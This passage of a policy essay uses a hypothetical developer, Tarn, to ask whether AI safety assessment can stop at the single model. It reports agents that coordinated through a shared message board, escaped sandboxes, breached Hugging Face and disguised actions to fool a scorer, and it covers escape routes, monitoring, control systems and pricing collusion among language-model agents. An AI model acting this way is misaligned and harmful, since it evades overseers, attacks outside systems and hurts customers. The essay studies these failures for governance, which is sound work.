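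Tests of one model could also have shown when it was most likely to misbehave. Agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to work. The software around the model also mattered. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and harness from Codex, its coding product, and found that attempts to compromise systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of their previous rate.

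These results support the broader reading of "single model", which includes the tools and safeguards that the developer supplies. If OpenAI had assessed the internal model together with its tools and safeguards, and acted on what it found, the attack might never have started.

### What only the group could reveal

Some of the agents' behaviour could not have appeared in a test of one agent. Wijk and colleagues describe experiments in which an agent risked failing its own task to learn something useful to the others. Some agents acted as recruiters, looking for agents with little computing budget left and pressing them to volunteer. Someone who had tested agents only in isolation, and seen how hard each one tried to pass, would not have expected any of them to give up its own score.

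Wijk and colleagues think that by cooperating in this way, the agents reached goals that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. If they are right, testing Tarn-4 by itself may underestimate what its copies can do together, and Tarn could wrongly conclude that the model is below a capability threshold.

Nobody tested this judgement by running the same agents with the same budgets but without a message board. The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse it. They warn that its summaries may have made the agents seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were. The agents sometimes failed to coordinate and came into conflict.

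The evidence that one model's work helped another is more direct. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent repeated an intrusion method that other agents had already worked out, and another used access it had found on the message board to read protected data. Testing GPT-5.6 Sol alone would show only what it could discover for itself. Before running Tarn-4 beside its successor, Tarn would need to know what a model could do with discoveries supplied by a more persistent one.

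Agents could affect each other without working on the same test. On 19 July, agents running on a third OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in a shared store, and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services. They succeeded partly because of the condition of the company's systems that day. A careful assessment of the third model would have missed this unless it also covered what the other models' agents had left behind.

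A defender of the single model as the unit to govern can object that the real fault was poor isolation, since agents that cannot reach one another cannot form a group. Better isolation might well have prevented the attack, but it depends on the computing environment that all the agents share, so checking it means assessing more than a model and its own safeguards.

### The monitoring replay

The defender's best reply is that OpenAI could have stopped the internal model's agents before they became dangerous by assessing that model properly and watching each agent, without studying the group. The model powered about 95% of the agents involved.

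OpenAI has since tested part of this claim. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes an expanded monitoring system and tests of it on recorded incidents. Business Today reports that OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded activity from July with the new safeguards. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes the alert would have given its staff time to intervene before the models reached any outside service, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

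The early stages of this system examine agents individually. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the first layer looks for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity, though it isn't used in the most advanced training runs. A second AI model then reviews an agent's recent reasoning and tool use, and if it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent looks at the fuller record. The replay therefore suggests that watching agents one at a time could have been enough to raise the alarm. This is plausible because the agents made little effort to hide their reasoning, and one of them wrote "We've found other agents!" when it discovered the board.

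The replay is still weak evidence about the next attack. OpenAI ran it on an incident whose details it already knew, using a system it had expanded in response to that incident. The replay also shows only that an alert would have gone out, not that anyone would have acted on it. On 27 June a real alert led staff to the message board, but they let the test continue.

An incident in September is a better test, since OpenAI did not know about it in advance. A model in training reached the live internet, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But the press reports describe a single model escaping, so the incident is weak evidence that the system would notice a group whose members each did something that looked harmless.

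Detecting such a group might require a different kind of monitoring. In July OpenAI recommended asking of a long-running agent "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" To ask this about a group, the company would have to combine the records of many agents' actions, because the whole plan might not appear in any one of them. Wijk and colleagues could reconstruct the attack only by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

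An individual agent's record may also be false. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts contained actions that an agent had disguised, all apparently small trials meant to fool the scorer rather than people. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. Even if OpenAI is right, a company has another way to catch tampering if it can compare one agent's record with what other agents received from that agent.

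More fundamentally, the defender's reply replaces assessing a model with supervising a company's operations. A test before the run would not be enough. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, criticises OpenAI for relying on a fixed assessment of the model's intent at the start of the test. He argues that a long task can create new risks as it proceeds, and that each change should prompt a new assessment of what the model can do and whether the task should continue.

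The monitoring also has to cover every place where the agents run. OpenAI could already read its models' reasoning in July, but it was not doing so for these tests. For models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra, it now monitors all evaluations and all training runs that use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It also monitors all internal use of Codex. To check that nothing is missing, an assessor would need a list of what the company runs. The assessor would also have to find out who receives the alerts and whether that person has the authority to stop a run.

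So the defender is probably right that OpenAI could have prevented this attack by watching individual agents, but wrong to conclude that assessing individual models would have been enough. OpenAI has broadened its own plans. It intends to train and test its models on interactions among many agents, and to treat "unauthorized cross-agent or cross-run coordination" as a reason to escalate an incident. After the attack, it paused some training for two weeks and said, in a statement quoted by the AI newsletter thezvi, that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", its safety framework. OpenAI says in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations will examine its safeguards and monitoring systems as well as the alignment of its models.

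### Anthropic's Risk Reports

A safety framework can cover all of a developer's models and agents without making the developer responsible for its rivals. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy calls for Risk Reports on the company's "models and actions" every three to six months. Anthropic can group similar models in a report instead of assessing each one from the beginning. The policy separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

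The word "actions" matters because a company can increase risk without changing any model. Suppose Tarn gives all its research agents access to one shared store of files, to save its engineers time. Tarn-4 is as capable as before, and its test results are still valid, but its copies can now leave messages for one another. A report on Tarn's models and actions would have an obvious place for this decision, while a report on Tarn-4 alone would not.

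Grouping models also makes sense when they are nearly the same. If Tarn adjusts Tarn-4 slightly for use in hospitals, repeating every test would be expensive and reveal little. But the models in the Hugging Face attack had been trained for different purposes and had different safeguards. A company that sorted them into separate groups and assessed each group carefully could still fail to ask what a model in one group would do with the discoveries of a model in another. A broad scope allows a company to study such interactions but does not guarantee that it will.

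Reports at these intervals are also too infrequent to replace monitoring. An agent first left a note for others on 12 May, and the breach of Hugging Face began on 11 July. Both events could fall between two Risk Reports, even if the company published them as often as the policy envisages. Periodic reports are better suited to questions whose answers change slowly, such as whether monitoring covers training as well as products, and whether warnings from different teams reach someone who can act on them.

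Even with these limits, the reports weaken an argument defenders often make, that anyone who looks beyond the single model must take on the entire ecosystem. Anthropic can describe what it is running itself without inspecting a rival's model or predicting a customer's behaviour.

### Regulating the company

Some legal scholars and policy writers want the law to make the same change. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that rules for the most advanced AI should apply to the large companies that develop it, instead of being triggered by features of a particular model, often the amount of computing used to train it. They would identify these companies by a measure such as spending on AI research and development. Ball has since gone to work for OpenAI, which such rules would cover; thezvi's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*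 lists him there in July 2026.

They argue in part that training compute is an unreliable guide to danger. A developer can improve a model's results without using more training compute by letting it reason longer on each problem. A fixed training-compute threshold can therefore miss a dangerous model or catch a harmless one, and lawmakers would have to keep revising it.

They also argue that some risks come from how a company behaves, such as guarding its research secrets badly or using powerful AI internally without enough supervision. Financial regulators, who face a similar problem with banks, supervise the institution as well as its products. A rule for large companies also spares small start-ups the cost of compliance, which was one of the main worries in the earlier dispute over regulating models.

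The most serious objection is that a company's size is also an unreliable guide to the danger its AI poses. A small company might build a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by starting from published weights, and a rule based on spending would not apply to it. A large company might spend heavily on AI that poses little danger. Companies could also divide their work among subsidiaries to stay below the spending threshold, unless the law counted related businesses together.

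Another objection is that a duty to manage the company's risks responsibly is much vaguer than a test of a model. Testing whether Tarn-4 can break into a practice network gives a fairly clear result, but Tarn might satisfy the broader duty with well-written policies that change little. Regulators could reduce this problem by basing coverage on the company, then requiring specific tests of its models and of its agents working together. They could also keep a separate rule for any model that crosses a danger threshold, so that a small developer with such a model would still be regulated.

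The Hugging Face attack is a reason to include the company in some form, because OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover that model. If OpenAI had a duty to report as a company, that duty could cover an attack by its agents whether or not the model behind them was meant for customers.

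## The release decision as the point of intervention

According to the release premise, a developer has its best chance to prevent harm when it decides whether, and on what terms, to sell a model. Companies sell most of the powerful models they build, although a review before release could not have stopped one that OpenAI was keeping to itself.

### OpenAI's release gate

A release gate is a review that a model must pass before its developer makes it available. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) describes one in detail. It covers three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI sets two thresholds for each. A model at the High threshold would significantly increase an existing danger, while one at the Critical threshold could create an unprecedented danger. The framework deals only with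 severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

If Tarn followed the same procedure, Tarn-4 would go through five steps:

1. Tarn's staff run automated tests, having decided in advance which scores would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. They send the results to a safety advisory group in a Capabilities Report.
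2. The advisory group, whose members are leaders within the company, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the tests leave room for doubt, the group can ask for slower work, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies by outsiders.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways severe harm could come about in the planned release, match each with safeguards, give evidence of how well these work, and assess the risk that remains.
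4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or proposes different terms, such as narrower access. It also considers comparable models that other companies have already deployed.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive has chosen, makes the decision and accepts the remaining risk. A committee of the board can review it, and the board itself can reverse it.

The advisory group cannot block a release. The company's leadership appoints its members and can decide without them.

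When OpenAI published this version in April 2025, it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company was still rewriting it in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI rated a model Critical under the existing version, and appears not to have published a successor since. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to the EU's AI Act, accompanies the older document and does not replace it.

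### Why defenders choose this moment

Nobody is in charge of the whole exchange between a hospital's assistant and an insurer's agent, but one person at Tarn decides whether to release Tarn-4. If that person ignores a bad test result, a court may later be able to establish who ignored it and what the test reports contained.

Tarn can also gather its evidence before anyone depends on the model. Once a thousand hospitals have built their maintenance around Tarn-4, withdrawing it would disrupt all of them, and Tarn might hesitate even if it had good reason to act. Before release, Tarn can delay without taking away anything customers already use.

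A single decision then affects every later use. If Tarn improves the model's refusals before release, it protects people from attackers it will never identify, without having to predict which customer's account they will use.

The argument is strongest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because it cannot take the copies back. Tarn can still publish next month if it waits and finds that the danger was small, but it can do very little if it publishes and then finds that the danger was large. OpenAI's framework accounts for this difference. When the company plans to publish a model's weights, its testers should consider retraining the model first, as an attacker could. If OpenAI decides to publish the weights of a model it already sells, it must review the model again unless the old reports still apply.

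### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports the results of further tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have learned about those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent ones. During that test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by human experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer.

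OpenAI gave Astra a Critical rating, the first for any of its models, and considered whether the safeguards were good enough. When testers tried to get around the model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI uses classifiers and account monitoring to catch attempts that get past the refusals. It also built a test from the hardest exercises in ExploitGym, the set its agents had been working on in July, and gave the models tempting opportunities to break into surrounding systems. Astra never tried to do so, while GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that protect the public product, tried in 56% of these tests.

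OpenAI decided to release the model as GPT-6 Astra, but on limited terms. A small group of testers would get access for advanced cybersecurity work, and other defenders would get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) described this as a change in OpenAI's launch strategy.

Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI put off releasing GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety criteria. On 17 November the company released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, for professional use.

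A release gate can change what a company sells and when. OpenAI offered most of what Astra could do while restricting the most dangerous part, and it held GPT-6.1 Astra back despite the commercial cost. But OpenAI ran the tests and judged the results itself. The 2025 framework contained no standard for Critical safeguards and required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified one. OpenAI developed its requirements for such a model in the same few weeks that it was deciding whether Astra met them.

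### Harm before release

OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but its research agents did not have them. The release premise holds only if little severe harm is possible before release, and much of OpenAI's work since July suggests that the company does not believe this.

After the attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research tasks where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

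During these weeks OpenAI began to isolate research tasks more strictly, so that an agent that broke into one service could not reach the internet through that service alone. It also set a rule that staff are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

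Kahn (2026) observes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the security upgrades made after the July attack were insufficient. The model that reached the live internet on 20 September exploited a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that the model used this route to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, and when it resumed training on 1 October, the models had no connection to the live internet.

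During the halt, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI would like these documents to become full safety cases, but it doubts they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the proposed evidence and safeguards. Developers would penalise models for exploiting flaws in their training exercises. They would also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which work must stop. Partly trained versions of a new model would attack its own sandbox to find weak points, and developers would store records of agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter.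 The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer would still need other rules for internal deployment and release.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model must pass a safety review before it advances to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on confinement. Once its employees start using the model, they can give it access to the internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal systems, so OpenAI has to depend more on monitoring and on the model's own good behaviour. After release, OpenAI also has to deal with misuse by large numbers of outsiders.

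Neither the July attack nor the September escape caused harm on the scale that OpenAI's framework defines as severe, as a defender of the release premise could point out, but the abilities that led OpenAI to restrict Astra's release were already present while OpenAI staff were training and testing the model. The 2025 framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, so even before the events of 2026, OpenAI was not relying on the release decision alone.

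Refusing to release a model can also leave much of the danger in place. Exame, summarising Axios interviews with more than two dozen people who knew about discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic, reports that some of the companies' unreleased models had become harder to control and might never reach the public. The options under discussion included keeping future models inside the laboratories and no longer training more advanced ones. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company does not eliminate the risk. If Tarn withholds a dangerous successor to Tarn-4 but lets it write code for every other Tarn product, the model can still cause harm even though the release gate worked as intended.

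### Changes after release

A developer also has to decide whether to release a model before it knows how people will use it. OpenAI treats each round of testing as a lower bound on what a model might do in practice, because people keep finding better tools and ways to use it. Testers can allow some margin for this, but they cannot test a model with tools that nobody has built yet.

Some later changes give the developer another chance to decide. Under OpenAI's framework, a company that lets customers retrain a model or adds a significant new feature may have to assess the model again. Suppose Tarn lets its hospital assistant exchange messages with suppliers' agents. Tarn-4 is unchanged, but a supplier's agent can now send it a harmful instruction. Since Tarn is making the change, it can review the risk first.

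A hospital might instead connect the assistant to its drug-ordering system without telling Tarn. Or an insurer might give its own agent the authority to settle claims, which would make a false message from a Tarn assistant much more costly. Tarn has made no new decision in either case, so nothing prompts it to review its earlier one.

However, a developer that hosts its model can do more after release than the release premise implies. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions in its products and can stop activity that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the model continues. For customers who connect their own software to Astra, the task stops. OpenAI can also widen access gradually, using what it learns from the first group of users to decide whether to admit the next.

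The release decision is therefore a company's last chance to intervene mainly when it publishes the model's weights. If the company keeps the model on its own servers, release is one important decision among several, and a mistake is easier to correct.

### What a delay buys

One developer's decision to hold back a model cannot prevent others from building something similar. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that models with published weights trail the best closed models by about four months. If that gap also applies to hacking, which it may not, then in early 2027 anyone could download a model with abilities like GPT-6 Astra's.

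Four months can be valuable if defenders use them. OpenAI was reporting the two flaws Astra found to the software's maintainers, and its early-access programme should let defenders find and fix others. A hospital that installs updates promptly would then be safer when attackers obtained a comparable model, but one that takes a year to install them would gain little. Four months would help less against biological weapons, because OpenAI's framework warns that society has few safeguards against a new pathogen, and nobody could build many more in that time.

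Pausing also uses up some of a developer's lead. OpenAI's 11-day halt in September was about a tenth of the four-month gap, and OpenAI says the halt hurt its competitive position. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its new models by six weeks, about a third of the gap. Closed competitors may be less than four months behind. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases but neither was stopping. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* doubts that OpenAI's restraint will last under commercial pressure.

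The benefit of withholding Tarn-4 therefore depends on how close Tarn's rivals are and how quickly defenders can make use of the delay. Tarn cannot learn either of these things by testing Tarn-4, however thoroughly. The fourth step of OpenAI's procedure partly accounts for this, since the advisory group has to consider what other companies have deployed. A developer needs some knowledge of the ecosystem to make a sound release decision, even if it is deciding only about its own model.

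### A series of gates

Defenders can accept nearly all of these objections to relying on release and still keep the single model as the unit of assessment. Tarn could review Tarn-4 before continuing a large training run, before employees use the model, before release, and whenever Tarn gives it important new tools. Tarn would make more decisions, but each would still be about Tarn-4.

OpenAI's three stages fit this description, and so does a proposal by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. A review would then be due when a model was about to pass a threshold, whether or not its developer planned to release it.

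Altman and Brockman would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. OpenAI also leaves open how anyone would enforce the thresholds.

A series of gates answers the objection that release comes too late. A review of the September training run could have included an attempt to escape through the network, which might have exposed the DNS mistake. The gates also partly answer the objection that release comes too early, because Tarn can repeat its assessment whenever it makes a significant change itself.

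But the earlier gates lack some of the advantages that made release attractive. Before a long training run, Tarn can test only an older model or an unfinished version of the new one, so it has less evidence. Outsiders also find it harder to hold the company to account, because they know when Tarn releases a model but may never hear about a training run or a new internal use.

Outside assessors could help with this. METR has agreed to look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce, another research organisation, will examine how good OpenAI's alignment tests are. In early 2027, Transluce may also learn how the results of such tests affect release decisions. But thezvi objects in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the planned assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

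Adding more approval points can also change what the developer assesses. OpenAI now has a system called Control Room that gives each research task its own identifier, whether it is a training experiment, a test or a data-processing job. The Insider reports that every task in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety justification. The software that runs the model requests permission from Control Room before producing an answer, and the model stops answering within 35 seconds of someone ordering a task to stop. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests until it is working again.

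Two tasks that use the same model can need separate approvals, because one might involve harmless data and the other a set of hacking tools. Defenders of the single model as the unit of governance can fit this into the broader reading of "single model", since they would be assessing the same model in several settings.

That reading is harder to maintain when the danger lies in something the tasks share. The September model escaped through a fault in the network, and OpenAI halted all its most capable models in response, including those that had not escaped. In July, agents working on separate exercises found one another through a shared service. Someone reviewing each exercise separately would have had no reason to consider what the agents might do once they met. Tarn could likewise review every task separately without ever considering whether it was safe to run them all at once.

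## Whether models that are safe alone are safe together

Suppose Tarn reviews every model it runs, each of its rivals does the same, and all the models pass. Someone who thinks frameworks need not look beyond the single model may feel that little danger is left. They would be assuming the composition premise, which holds that if every developer makes its own models safe, the models are safe together. The strong conclusion depends on this premise, unless someone else, such as a regulator, deals with whatever danger remains.

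Whether models that are safe alone are safe together depends largely on what "safe" means. If a safe model is one that contributes to no harm in any setting, they are safe together by definition, but no developer can establish this by testing its model alone. Developers can establish safety if it only means passing their tests, but models that each pass may still cause harm together.

### Safety in a particular setting

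McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, compare how AI developers assess models with how engineers assess cars, aircraft and medical devices. They call the developers' work upstream safety, because it mostly examines what a general-purpose model can do, whatever its eventual use. Downstream safety examines a product in the setting where people will use it. Their example is a humanoid robot. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory it mainly endangers maintenance staff, who need to disable its autonomy before they start work.

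Engineers sometimes assess a part before they know where it will be used. ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, calls such a part a "safety element out of context", and McDermid and colleagues compare testing AI models to assessing one. They warn that this kind of assessment is hard to do well. One of them advised on an electric motor that a carmaker might fit to every wheel or only at the rear. Covering all the possible arrangements was more complex than analysing one actual design, and a general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

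McDermid and colleagues still want developers to run upstream tests, because the results can guide the people who assess the finished product. If Tarn finds that Tarn-4 becomes unreliable when conditions differ from its training data, a hospital's engineers still have to test the finished product, but they know to check for that problem.

### Agents in a market

Two sellers can each follow sensible instructions and still leave their customers paying too much. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents running on GPT-4 set prices for rival firms in runs of 300 periods. In every period, an agent saw both firms' recent prices and its own firm's sales and profits, then chose a new price. It could leave notes for itself but could not send messages to its rival. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not mention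 cooperation.

Each product cost 1 to make. The researchers used 1.47 as the competitive price because, when both firms charged it, neither could have gained in a single period by changing its own price. A single owner of both firms would have earned most by charging 1.92.

The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One set told the agents to explore pricing strategies without undermining profit, while the other reminded them that undercutting a rival usually increases sales. Prices ended above the competitive level under both sets. The first set led to profits close to a monopolist's, and the second led to an average price of 1.69.

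Concern about price wars seems to be part of the explanation. When the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a warning against price wars, the agent charged slightly more.

Fish and colleagues had also tested GPT-4 as the only seller in a market. In all three runs it found a price close to the most profitable one, which is what a shop wants from a pricing tool. Someone who tested the model alone would have had no reason to object. The harm to customers appeared only with a second agent, which should have competed but largely didn't. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the two-seller experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first set of instructions, and prices averaged 1.79.

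Tarn could discover this much without involving its rivals, by letting copies of Tarn-4 compete. But real sellers may use models from different developers. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, built markets of four sellers from cheap models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and one from DeepSeek. Lee set their reasoning to the minimum and ran each market 20 times, for 200 periods per run. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05.

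The table shows what share of the extra profit from monopoly pricing the sellers captured in eight of Lee's eleven markets. A negative figure means they earned less than they would have under competition, because they charged either too little or so much that customers stayed away.

| Models setting the prices | Share of extra profit captured | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
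| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −4% | 1.55 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

Prices were high in markets that ran entirely on Claude or entirely on GPT, but when Lee put the two models together, the average price fell below both. Claude and Gemini together captured more of the extra profit than either did with copies of itself. A developer that tested only copies of its own model could therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk. Darius and colleagues allow for overestimates too, since harmful behaviour in parts of a system does not always make the whole system harmful.

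But Lee's results varied widely between runs. On Lee's main statistical test, none of the mixed markets differed reliably from the average of the matching single-model markets, after correction for the number of comparisons. The clearest pattern was that prices settled in at least 14 of the 20 runs in every market without GPT, and in at most five in every market with it. OpenAI could have suspected this from testing only its own model, because prices in the all-GPT market never settled.

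Another danger is that an agent may act on a malicious instruction from another agent. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which customers' agents search for businesses, question the businesses' agents and buy from them. Microsoft reports that smaller models such as GPT-4o were vulnerable to malicious instructions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on larger networks, in which even GPT-5 struggled and single malicious messages spread.

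A model that resists manipulation in a market may therefore be less secure in a network. But Microsoft's summary names different models for the two settings, so some of the difference may come from the models.

### Errors that models share

Models can also fail together without interacting. Engineers call it a common mode failure when several systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they share a software design. McDermid and colleagues expect two AI models trained on the same data to have similar limitations. They ask what would happen if the booking systems for every kind of transport went wrong together.

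In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers that 71 models had given to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more choices per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

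Using models from different companies gave little protection against shared errors. On the first leaderboard, after allowing for accuracy, two models from the same developer matched on their errors only about two percentage points more often than models from different developers. More accurate models also made more similar errors, so the problem could get worse as models improve. Some of the agreement may come from the questions, since some wrong answers might mislead any model or person.

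Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real résumés. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen independently, about 0.3% would have got none. Some of that difference is justified, because good human recruiters would also agree that some people are unsuited to a job.

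Shared errors are especially dangerous when people use several models to check the same work. Suppose a hospital checks every repair by its Tarn assistant with three models from different developers, each of which misses 5% of faults. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three models miss a fault is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. If the misses are perfectly correlated, all three models miss the same faults, so 1 in 20 gets through, 400 times as many as when the misses are independent.

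Even a small overlap in what the models miss lets many more faults through. Suppose all three models miss the same 1% of faults, perhaps because their training data contained nothing similar, and miss other faults independently. Each check still misses 5% overall, but about 80 of the 8,000 faults get past all three.

If each developer tested only its own model, all three would report a 5% miss rate in each of these cases. The hospital could tell the cases apart by planting 1,000 faults and running all three checks on them. It should expect about 50 faults to get past all three checks if their errors are perfectly correlated, about 10 with the small overlap, and probably none if the errors are independent.

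Finding the faults that all three models miss doesn't require running them together. For the two leaderboards, Kim and colleagues used existing records of each model's answers to the same questions. If developers all tested their models on the same faults and published which ones each model missed, outsiders could find the overlap. A defender could therefore still argue that each developer should test its own model alone, provided developers share a set of tests and somebody compares the results.

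The hospital needs to know how often all its checks are wrong together. The 60% figure does not give this directly, because it is the rate at which two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In an experiment closer to the hospital's case, Kim and colleagues used one model to mark other models' answers. It overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted mistakes that it would have made too. McDermid and colleagues similarly worry that safety cases in which an AI adviser vouches for another AI are prone to common mode failure unless the adviser is a different model with different training data.

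### Harm divided between models

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that people can misuse a combination of models even when each one is safe alone. This is the most direct counterexample to the premise that models that are safe alone are safe together, because each model can behave as its developer intended.

Tarn's usual tests would detect some of this danger. Its break-in tests measure skills that an attacker might borrow, whatever other models the attacker uses. But a model that falls below the capability threshold on its own may still supply an ability that another model lacks. Refusal tests would reveal less, because Tarn-4 might never have to produce anything that looks harmful.

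### What each developer could fix alone

A defender can reply that many of these failures are faults in individual models, and that each developer can train its own model to avoid them. Tarn could train Tarn-4 to refuse collusion and to report suspicious behaviour by other agents. This would work well against an agent that openly proposes a cartel. Fish and colleagues mention an experiment by Andon Labs in which agents colluded by communicating with each other. If Tarn's agent refuses an offer to collude in a market with two sellers, there is no cartel, even if the rival's model has no such training.

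Training can also reduce the spread of malicious messages by teaching agents to recognise harmful instructions and report them instead of passing them on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune in Microsoft's market, which suggests that some models can already resist many such attacks. In a large network, the messages may still spread through other agents, so Tarn can protect its own hospitals more reliably than it can protect everyone else.

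Silent collusion is harder to prevent because no model makes an offer that another could refuse. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said it would not, yet their GPT-4 agents kept prices high. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested two ways of preventing collusion in markets where pairs of sellers choose how much to produce. According to Lee, instructing the models not to collude did not reduce collusion, but enforcement from outside the models did. An instruction is weaker than training, though, so the experiment does not show whether training would work.

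Some evidence suggests that changing only one agent can help. Fish and colleagues paired an agent that had the profit-focused instructions with one that had the reminder about undercutting. The first agent charged less than it had against an agent like itself, and the second earned more than the first. Tarn might therefore be able to make a market more competitive by changing only its own agents, without putting its customers at a disadvantage. However, both agents still charged more than the competitive price. Tarn would also have to test its agents against others to confirm that its training had worked.

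This reply does little to address shared errors, because a model cannot report a fault it does not detect. Tarn can make its check more accurate, but it cannot know whether the remaining errors match its rivals' without comparing them. The reply also does little about harm divided between models, because a model trained to refuse innocent-looking work would turn away legitimate customers. Tarn could look for suspicious patterns in an account's requests, but it would not see what the same person asked another company's model to do.

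### From the laboratory to real use

The defender can also object that laboratory markets are too simple to show what happens in real ones. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market leaves out many of the complexities of real markets. They tried random changes in demand and gave one seller a better product, and prices still stayed above the competitive level. But their sellers never faced a new competitor or a manager who overruled the software.

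Lee cites some evidence from real markets. Assad and colleagues (2024) found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. That software was older and simpler than a language model, so the research supports the general worry about algorithmic pricing more than it supports the results for any particular AI. Fish and colleagues report that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have recently adopted generative AI pricing tools, which may allow more direct tests.

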